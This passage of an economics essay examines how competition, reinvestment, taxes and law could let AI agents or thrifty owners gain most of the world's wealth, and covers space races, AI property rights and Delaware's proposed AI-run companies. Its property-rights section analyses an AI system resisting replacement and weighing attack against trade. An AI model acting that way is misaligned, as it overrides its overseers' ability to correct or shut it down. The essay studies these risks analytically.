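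Dai also doubted that people could copy strategies too subtle for them to understand. An assistant that defers to its owner's mistakes should do worse than a rival that doesn't. Christiano replied that the owner only needs to ask for useful resources and continued control over them. The assistant could then work out the details, with judgement as good as any rival's. This answer is reasonable if developers can build such an assistant, but people might still choose badly. Christiano worried that some would hand their resources to an AI system with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

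### Human goals without human workers

People can copy a strategy without doing the work themselves. The labour, the values that direct it and the things people value can be separate. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. In an automated economy, human workers would almost certainly be too slow and expensive to compete, but AI systems could earn money and defend property for human owners, who could then spend the proceeds on things that no competitive business would buy.

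This arrangement could put people at a disadvantage in two ways. First, it is difficult to get AI systems to pursue the right goal. Developers can easily count clicks, for example, but it is much harder to measure whether someone's life is going well. Second, the goal itself may be a handicap, since an honest owner has to turn down profitable frauds however obedient the AI is. Progress in training AI systems could therefore solve the first problem without solving the second.

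### Races that waste resources

Sometimes everyone can copy the winning strategy and everyone ends up worse off. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, but neither wants to be the weaker one. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) mathematically models a similar race between interstellar colonists like those described earlier. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty site, so the first seed to arrive gets it.

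The number of new colonies that each colony at the front can expect to found is

G = R/(C × A).

R is the resources a colony has built up, minus those used for a launch site, C is the resources needed for each seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey. Colonists choose how long to wait, how fast to travel and how far to go. If G were greater than one, colonists could pull ahead by giving up some of this growth to launch earlier or travel farther. At the front, G therefore falls to one, and each colony uses everything it has to replace itself a little farther out.

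The model also shows how much colonists would spend on a small advantage. Suppose only one seed in a trillion survives the journey. If a tougher design halves the danger along each part of the route, one in a million survives, so it is worth spending up to a million times as much on each seed.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that can't support fast growth would remain, though the colonists who fell behind would rush to catch up instead of building anything lasting. In his model, Hanson assumes that all colonists have the same preferences, and he largely ignores slower groups that might follow and use what the first wave left.

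A simpler example shows how much a race can waste. Two civilisations each own half of one galaxy and want a second, empty one. Each burns part of what it owns to get there, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to how much each has burned. If a civilisation burns a and its rival burns b, it ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

galaxies. When both try to maximise this amount, each burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it owns. They still divide the new galaxy equally, so each finishes with 0.75 galaxies instead of the 1 it would have had under a treaty. Both would gain from a treaty if each could trust the other to keep it.

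### Rivals that want only to expand

Suppose one civilisation cares only about expanding into the new galaxy, and so burns everything it has. The other does best by burning about 0.21 galaxies.

| | Left of the old galaxy | Gained in the new galaxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side, with a treaty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Each side, in an ordinary race | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary side, against a rival that only wants to expand | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
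| Rival that only wants to expand | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The ordinary side could copy its rival by burning everything, but it would finish with 0.50 galaxies instead of 0.59. Copying would make more sense if many more galaxies lay beyond this one, because a larger foothold would then be worth more. In a long race, an actor that wants to use resources can match its rival most of the way and has good reason to hold back only near the end.

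A treaty might not help against a rival that enjoys burning resources or building weapons for its own sake. But a rival that only wants as much territory as possible might accept three quarters of the new galaxy to call off the race. The ordinary side would keep its half of the old galaxy and gain a quarter of the new one, for a total of 0.75 galaxies. That is better than racing but worse than an equal split, because the rival's willingness to burn everything acts as a threat.

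Threats can also succeed against a careful actor that has the same weapons as its rival. Suppose either side can start a conflict that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. Each side values its own victory at 3 and destruction at 0. The reckless side also values its rival's victory at 0, but the careful side values it at 2 because people would at least survive.

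If neither side starts a conflict, each has an even chance of prevailing, which is worth 1.5 to the reckless side. Starting one gives the reckless side a 60% chance of winning 3, which is worth 1.8, so it will start one if the careful side waits. The careful side can therefore expect 1.2 from waiting, 1.8 from starting a conflict itself and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. A patient investor can copy a rival's saving rate more easily than a rival's indifference to disaster.

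### Scruples, fragile people and persuasion

Moral constraints can slow the growth of wealth, just as yearly spending does. If an honest firm turns down deals that would have added one percentage point to its annual growth, and an otherwise identical rival accepts them, the honest firm's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 27% in a century. But honesty can also be an advantage. Among the AI agents that ran competing vending machines, the winner paid customers far more in refunds than the agent that kept breaking truces. Constraints are the greatest disadvantage when the most competitive strategy requires exploitation, suffering or tyranny. Free societies have done well over the past century, but that is a short time and a small sample of the possible arrangements.

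Protecting living people could cost much more than feeding and housing them, because people are easy to kill and can't be restored from backups. Food and housing may cost a roughly fixed sum, which fast growth soon makes trivial. But if threatening people becomes cheaper as technology improves, the cost of protecting them could grow along with the economy.

Some goals may also be easier to spread by persuasion. An actor can act sooner if it doesn't first consider whether its plan causes suffering, even if it would have regretted the plan on reflection.

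We can always imagine a rival with an advantage over any given set of goals, so a list like this can make the problem look worse than it is. How serious it is depends on whether such rivals will arise and get enough resources to matter. Actors that want only to expand seem the most worrying, because learning more about other people's interests wouldn't change their behaviour. They might still be intelligent, and perhaps conscious, since building starships and solving new problems takes skill, but their lives might not be worth living.

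One remedy is to stop people from creating such actors or to keep them small. That might require close control over technology or even a world authority, which could itself become tyrannical or stagnant.

### Whether defence is easier than attack

The danger is smaller if settlers can keep what they reach. Targets in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to attack, so the first settler to arrive might need only a small fraction of its own to defend them. Someone who gives this an 80% chance might expect to lose about a fifth of the future's value to actors that want only to expand, even if nobody tried to stop them.

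Burning more fuel also saves less and less time near the speed of light. Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy, and the probe arrives less than 1% sooner. Reaching 99.99% more than triples the energy again and cuts the travel time by less than 0.1%. A civilisation could use resources for more probes or armed escorts instead, but speed alone probably gives it little reason to consume whole galaxies.

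*Space races* raises another objection to Hanson's model. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Probes that fly much farther would go through few generations and need limited resources. But the long-range model wasn't designed for maximum speed, so competition might push its settlers towards different strategies.

It seems too early to be confident about how war in space would go. The most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge. An attacker might be able to destroy whole regions with few resources, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a different state. Physicists don't know whether anyone could cause this. If attack is easier than defence, peaceful settlers would have to keep arming against rivals willing to put everything into weapons.

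Property law does a similar job in an economy. If courts reliably protect ownership, a firm that only wants to grow can outbid others for new assets but can't take what they already own. A patient owner could then stop reinvesting when growth slows and enjoy the income, even though the growing firm's share kept rising.

### Whether competition will keep shaping values

The argument for copying also depends on the owner's goals lasting until it is time to spend. This requires successors with the same goals, and checking for this takes time and money. Actors that don't care what their successors want can skip the checks, adopt new designs sooner and spread faster.

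Suppose two lineages of AI agents start with equal wealth and the same goal. The careful lineage checks its successors, which slows its growth by one percentage point a year. The careless lineage doesn't, and each year 3% of its wealth that still serves the original goal passes to successors with other goals, who are just as careless. After a century, the careful lineage owns 27% of their combined wealth and still uses all of it for the original goal. The careless lineage owns the other 73%, but only about 4% of the combined total belongs to members who kept that goal.

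Checking that successors keep a goal serves that goal better, yet most of the wealth still ends up with successors whose goals have drifted. This result would reverse if unchecked successors often failed or fought each other. Carelessness probably helps most when there is new territory or technology to exploit, because speed then matters most. Reliable copying should be worth more in a settled economy, where growth has slowed.

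Wei Dai raised a version of this objection to Christiano's original argument in the comments on *Why might the future be good?*. He asked whether people would build systems with stable goals before competition had changed those goals much further. He also doubted that such systems could keep up with AI systems of other designs. Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would handle the transition, but put the probability below 90%.

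The historical evidence for each side is weak. Some countries lost control of their colonies but still spread their language and customs widely. The most powerful societies today aren't the ones that police their members' beliefs most strictly. But people can't copy themselves or inspect one another's minds, and AI systems may be able to do both. However, they could also redesign themselves far more radically than people can, which would make their goals harder to preserve.

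In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that people who put less weight on long-term reproduction must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. His examples include building a useful bridge or inventing something for everyone's benefit at the expense of one's own lineage. A patient altruist could reinvest the money and build the bridge later, but only if their successors keep the same goal.

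Christiano was more hopeful. He expected long-term preferences to win and thought that people's wishes for the distant future were mostly generous, though he admitted that his evidence came mainly from academics and intellectuals. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three premises of his argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. That seems the safer judgement, because an extremely patient owner can still want something terrible.

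A single government might not end the competition either, since its own departments and AI systems could still compete for influence. Hanson (2008) points out that in nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but little coordinates on larger scales. Which tendencies spread would depend on whether our descendants coordinated better than that during a crucial period.

Even if competition continues, the starting point could matter. Animals keep many traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce selection since then. Developers might therefore have more lasting influence if they build AI systems whose own lives and aims people would be glad to see continue, rather than rely on an AI servant to keep one fixed human goal forever.

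## Allowing for scarce resources, taxes and law

Most of the calculations so far assume that wealth can keep growing and that its owners can keep it. But land and energy are limited, states can tax large fortunes, and the law can stop an AI system from owning anything.

### When land and energy run short

Robots can build more robots, but they can't build more land. As machines multiply, each new one adds less, because the others already use the best sites and the cheapest energy. Economists often model this with the equation

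Y = K^(1−α) R^α,

where Y is output, K is capital that machines can reproduce, R is the fixed supply of natural resources, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of those resources. Ignoring wear and tear, the return on capital falls in proportion to K^(−α).

Trammell and Patel put the resource share at about 5% of world income today. At that share, a thousandfold increase in capital would lower a 30% return only to about 21%. If the share were one third, the same increase would lower the return to 3%. If thrifty owners reinvest 90% of their income and spenders 50%, the growth gap between them would shrink from 12 percentage points to 8.5 with the 5% share and to 1.2 with the one-third share. As before, the gap doesn't shrink if the spenders consume a fixed fraction of their wealth instead.

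Landowners can benefit from other people's reinvestment. Suppose investors require a return of 12% and rents grow by 10% a year along with the economy. Land then needs to yield only 2% a year in rent, because its price rises by the other 10%. If a landowner spends all the rent and never sells, their wealth still grows as fast as the economy. This owner reinvests nothing in the ordinary sense but, like Ada, consumes 2% of their wealth each year.

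Landowners' share of income could even rise. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to owners of natural resources if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, though the owners' share may stay low for a long time before then. A family that owned 1% of the world's natural resources and nothing else would see its share of world income rise from 0.05% to about 1%, even if it had always spent all its rent.

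Most people don't own the right kind of land for this. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and it is typically their home. A house is valuable mainly because of the building or because other people live nearby, and neither helps anyone make robots. For the price of the median American house, a buyer could get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Poor countries may not gain much from their natural resources either, because foreigners may own a large share of them. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example.

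### How much selection can happen before growth ends

The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as people use. If output grows in step with energy use, growth within the Solar System must end by the time output has grown 20-trillion-fold. The table shows how far selection would get by then if high reinvestors start with 1% of wealth and the growth gap is four percentage points.

| Growth of output | Time until the economy uses all the Sun's energy | High reinvestors' share by then |
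|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1,020 years | Almost 100% |
| 10% a year | 306 years | 99.95% |
| 30% a year | 102 years | 37% |
| Doubling every month | 3.7 years | 1.2% |

A very fast boom could therefore end before thrift had made much difference. But if the two groups reinvest 90% and 50% of their income, the result depends only on total growth, not its speed, and the high reinvestors end up owning more than 99.9%. Shortages of materials could also end growth much sooner, while more efficient machines could prolong it.

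Exponential growth can't continue for long beyond the Solar System, because nothing travels faster than light. If settlers spread in every direction at nearly that speed, the volume they have reached after t years is proportional to t³. The resources within reach then grow at a rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.03% after 10,000 years. (The galaxy is a fairly flat disc, so growth would eventually be slower still.)

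If one actor reinvests 90% of its returns and everyone else reinvests 50%, total wealth has to grow about 600-fold for the first actor's share to rise from 1% to half. The frontier would then have to be about 8.5 times as far from home as when it started. If it started 100 light-years away, that would take about 750 years, compared with 38 years when capital returns a steady 30%.

Once nobody can reach new resources or use the old ones better, reinvestment can no longer add to total wealth, and Ada can gain only what somebody else sells. Ben can spend all his income and still keep his share indefinitely. If he keeps spending more than that, he has to sell land to Ada until he has none left, like the impatient households in Becker's model.

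Other kinds of competition might get stronger at that point. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that population could grow until income per person fell to subsistence level. Rapid technological change keeps altering which practices succeed, so if it stopped, competition would have time to spread the ones that worked best. Secure property would protect owners from some of this competition, but it wouldn't help people who owned nothing.

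### A wealth tax as leakage

Suppose AI agents start with 1% of all wealth, and their fortunes grow four percentage points a year faster than people's. A state taxes the agents' wealth at a yearly rate τ and gives the money to people, who treat it like the rest of their wealth. By the balance for leakage worked out earlier, people's long-run share of wealth is

τ/Δ.

A tax of 1% against a four-point gap therefore leaves people with 25%.

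| Yearly tax | Human share of wealth after 100 years | After 200 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 3% | 0% |
| 1% | 84% | 37% | 25% |
| 2% | 93% | 74% | 50% |
| 4% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Taxing people at the same rate does not change these totals, as long as people as a group receive all the proceeds. If the gap is twelve points, keeping the human share at 25% requires a tax of 3% a year.

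These figures also depend on people keeping much of the money invested. If they spend each payment at once, a 1% tax on the agents only narrows the gap from four points to three, and the human share of wealth still falls towards zero. People could live very well in the meantime, because the payments would grow with the agents' wealth. If the agents spent 1% of their wealth a year and paid another 1% in tax, people would eventually account for about half of all consumption while owning almost nothing. They would depend heavily on the state continuing to pay.

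### Taxing capital that can move

Trammell and Patel want a global, steeply progressive capital tax. They accept that it would slow growth by more than a similar tax does today, because reinvestment itself would drive growth in an automated economy.

In the example above, once the shares have settled, the whole economy grows at the same rate as the agents' wealth after tax. A country with a 1% tax therefore grows one percentage point a year more slowly than a country where untaxed agents own nearly everything. If the two had equal output at that point, the taxing country would have 27% of their combined output a century later. So a tax that protects people's share of their country's wealth could also reduce that country's share of world wealth.

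The loss would be bigger if capital left the country. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the low-tax country. At a 5% return, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At a 100% return, this takes no more than a year. The shift is faster if the machines wear out quickly, as AI chips do.

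Automation would also give capital more places to go. A factory that needs no workers could operate in an empty desert, in international waters or in space. Today's tax havens have small economies because they have few workers, so larger countries can put pressure on them. In 2010 the United States threatened to put a 30% tax on payments from the US to foreign banks that hid American account holders, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. An automated tax haven wouldn't need workers to grow, so it might become too powerful for other countries to threaten.

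Owners can't move land to avoid a tax, and taxing land doesn't reduce its supply. But a land tax can't raise more than the land earns, and Trammell and Patel conclude that taxing natural resources wouldn't be enough to contain inequality. Such a tax might still achieve a lot when returns are high. If yearly output is 30% of all wealth and resources earn 5% of output, a tax that takes all resource income raises 1.5% of total wealth each year. By the formula above, that would leave people with about 37% of wealth if the gap is four points, or 12% if it is twelve.

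A flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid discouraging saving. However, in a note added in January 2026, Trammell says it would still let ownership eventually become completely concentrated. The essay also suggests making rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American foundations must. This would narrow the growth gap directly, but it amounts to a 100% tax on saving above some level. People with little capital might instead need a limit on how quickly they could spend the assets their descendants would live on.

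### Whether an AI system can own property

Under American law in 2026, AI systems can't own property in their own right. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes them as having no rights or duties and belonging to the companies that create them.

Several states have also ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, the status that lets people and companies own property and sign contracts. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That article listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts it among four that have passed. A bill in Ohio would explicitly bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*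 (2025).

Companies can own property, so an AI system might control wealth by running one. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a way to do this without a human owner. Someone would set up a limited liability company (LLC), write an agreement requiring it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. This probably wouldn't work everywhere, partly because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days.

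John Nay, founder of the company Norm Ai, argued in a 2023 essay that nothing in several states' law clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company. He and Delaware's secretary of state, Patibanda-Sanchez, repeat the point in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). But according to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez had told a state commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC in Delaware, because the rules require human involvement at various points.

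Delaware may create a new kind of company managed by an AI agent, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). It could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits in its own name (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), sets up a 30-month trial. The AIC's only member would be an existing Delaware company or other organisation, which would have to show that it could shut the agent down. On 19 November, Quinn (2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*) reported that nobody had yet introduced the bill.

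An AIC would therefore give an AI agent control of property without making the agent its owner, much like the arrangement described at the start, in which AI managers decide what to do with the earnings but people keep the shares. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez defend the AIC mainly as a way to hold someone responsible when an AI agent causes harm. The company would have assets that victims could claim, and PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* says that the member could lose its protection from the company's debts if it gave the company too little capital.

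The economist Claudio Zucca sees a weakness in such capital requirements. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Zucca points out that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business into many. Suppose an owner puts $100 million into a single company. If it causes $50 million of harm, the victims can recover all of it. If the owner had divided the money equally among 100 companies and only one was liable, the victims could recover just $1 million. Owners who took big risks could keep their gains and leave most of their losses to others, which would help reckless investors outgrow careful ones.

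### The case for and against property rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, because this would make violent conflict less likely. Suppose a company owns a highly capable AI system whose goals only partly match the company's. The company would gain by replacing the system, so the system has a reason to resist. Each side may then do best by disabling the other first, although both would prefer peace.

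Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't solve this, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable. Trade gives both sides a continuing reason to keep the peace. An AI system might, for example, provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals.

A simple calculation shows when this should work. Suppose an AI system with a discount rate of 5% gains $5 billion a year from trade, which makes future trade worth $100 billion to it today. An attack has an even chance of bringing it $150 billion and otherwise leaves it with nothing, so attacking is worth $75 billion on average and trade is the better choice. If people become less useful and trade brings only $3 billion a year, future trade is worth $60 billion and the system does better by attacking.

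Property rights may therefore protect people only while they have enough to offer. Salib and Goldstein think people could have enough to offer for a long time. Even if AI systems become better than people at everything, the systems' time may be so valuable that they gain by leaving some tasks to humans.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that giving AI almost any rights, including allowing companies run only by machines, would lead step by step to human disempowerment. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have wouldn't justify treating them as persons. They want a human in control of every AI system, a register of the systems, and records of their decisions that a court can read.

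Both sides could be right. Giving AI agents property rights might make a violent takeover less likely and a peaceful decline in humans' share of wealth more likely, since the agents could then lawfully get their first capital. A wealth tax could limit that decline. A state could also let AI agents spend what they earned but not buy land or shares, although they might still invest in their own abilities.

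Banning AIs from owning assets would be the surest way to stop them from building up wealth legally. But it wouldn't stop thrifty human owners from building up wealth faster than other people, and it wouldn't make AI managers pay out a company's earnings.

### Trusts and dividends

The law can also limit how long people keep a fortune growing untouched. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a family trust could generally last only until 21 years after the death of someone alive when it began, usually about a century. High reinvestors need slightly longer than that to go from 1% of wealth to half if their wealth grows four percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. Most Western countries have also abolished fee tails, which forced land to pass intact from one heir to the next.

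However, many places have loosened their limits on trusts. South Dakota abolished the rule against perpetuities in 1983, and several American states now allow trusts to last for 1,000 years or forever. In 2009 England ended most of the restrictions on accumulation that dated back to Thellusson's will, though charities can generally accumulate income for only 21 years. A 1,000-year trust would have enough time to complete a takeover if nobody seized or mismanaged it.

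Companies face few limits on how much they reinvest. American directors usually decide whether to pay dividends, and courts rarely overrule them. Michigan's supreme court did so in 1919, when it made Ford pay its shareholders about $19 million, but it let the company go ahead with its expansion. The United States taxes some companies that keep more profit than their business reasonably needs, though building another factory would normally count as a need.

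US property companies known as real estate investment trusts must pay out at least 90% of their taxable income to shareholders, though they can still grow by selling new shares. A similar rule for AI-run firms would let shareholders decide whether to spend the profits or reinvest them. That could protect people from managers who never paid anything out, but it wouldn't stop thrifty shareholders from growing richer relative to the others.

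### Whether people can choose a different outcome

A state that taxes or restricts capital may lose ground to states that don't. Assadi calls the possible result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an early example. The first farmers had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

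Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which might let humanity choose its future instead:

- A world government could ban practices that gave competitors an advantage.
- Strong coordination between states could do the same without a central authority.
- A strong advantage for defence over attack could let communities safely ignore rivals that were outgrowing them.

Suppose competition is sure to decide the future if there is no world government, states fail to coordinate, and defence has no strong advantage. We can then get a minimum probability of an evolutionary future by multiplying the chances of these three conditions, each estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. If the chances are 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. These numbers are invented, but someone would need to be very confident about at least one of the conditions to get a minimum close to zero.

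A world government could form by agreement or by conquest, and unequal growth could make conquest easier. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. By the share equation, a country that grew as much relative to the rest of the world as Britain did would go from 15% to only about 76%, though that might be enough for conquest.

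States have sometimes coordinated without a common government, as when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi mentions a proposal for environmental treaties in which each country deposits money that it loses if it breaks the agreement. The same method could support a global capital tax, but the deposit would have to exceed what a country could gain by becoming a tax haven, and in a fast-growing economy that gain could be enormous.

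Rival states might also build machines together to enforce a treaty, but each would have to trust the software. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote deceptive inspection software for a nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program looked legitimate but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

Good defences would help people who wanted to enjoy their wealth instead of competing. Sea travel was once so difficult that hunter-gatherers on remote islands could keep their way of life while farmers took over the continents. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another. Secure communities might still own a shrinking share of everything, but they wouldn't have to copy their rivals.

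A world government would do most to stop selection between states, because it could collect the same capital tax everywhere, leaving no tax haven to outgrow the rest. It could also be the most dangerous remedy. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that people under a worldwide dictatorship would have no freer country to compare it with. The rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival state, and stagnation might help them stay in power. Assadi thinks coordination between states may be a more promising aim.

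In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib would rather rely on markets and democracy, which they think can handle even an automated economy that spreads through space. They compare today's fears with those of Karl Marx, who expected the concentration of capital to end in crisis. Instead, wages rose and democratic governments built welfare states. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

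This comparison is only somewhat reassuring, because workers in Marx's time gained from the growth of capital, and full automation would largely end those gains. Markets would also tend to move assets to the owners who most wanted to keep them, which is how those who reinvest most gain share.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about redistribution doesn't depend on wages, because if most voters lost their jobs, they would have a strong reason to demand taxes on AI. Kulveit and colleagues warned that a government funded by such taxes would have little reason to care about its citizens, as in some oil states. Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own the oil and need few people to sell it. If many citizens owned AI systems, the government would still need their cooperation. If one company owned all the systems, its owners would have few votes, and everyone else could agree to tax or seize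 the company.

That seems plausible for a democracy whose officials still obey the voters, but less so when countries compete, because a tax that is popular at home could still drive capital abroad.

Voters could use a wealth tax to protect the human share only if people kept control of elections. Goldstein and Salib recognise that giving every AI system a vote would let whoever could afford the most computing power buy an election. They suggest capping AI systems' combined share of the vote or limiting how fast those systems can reproduce. Without a rule like this, the agents who paid the wealth tax could vote to abolish it.
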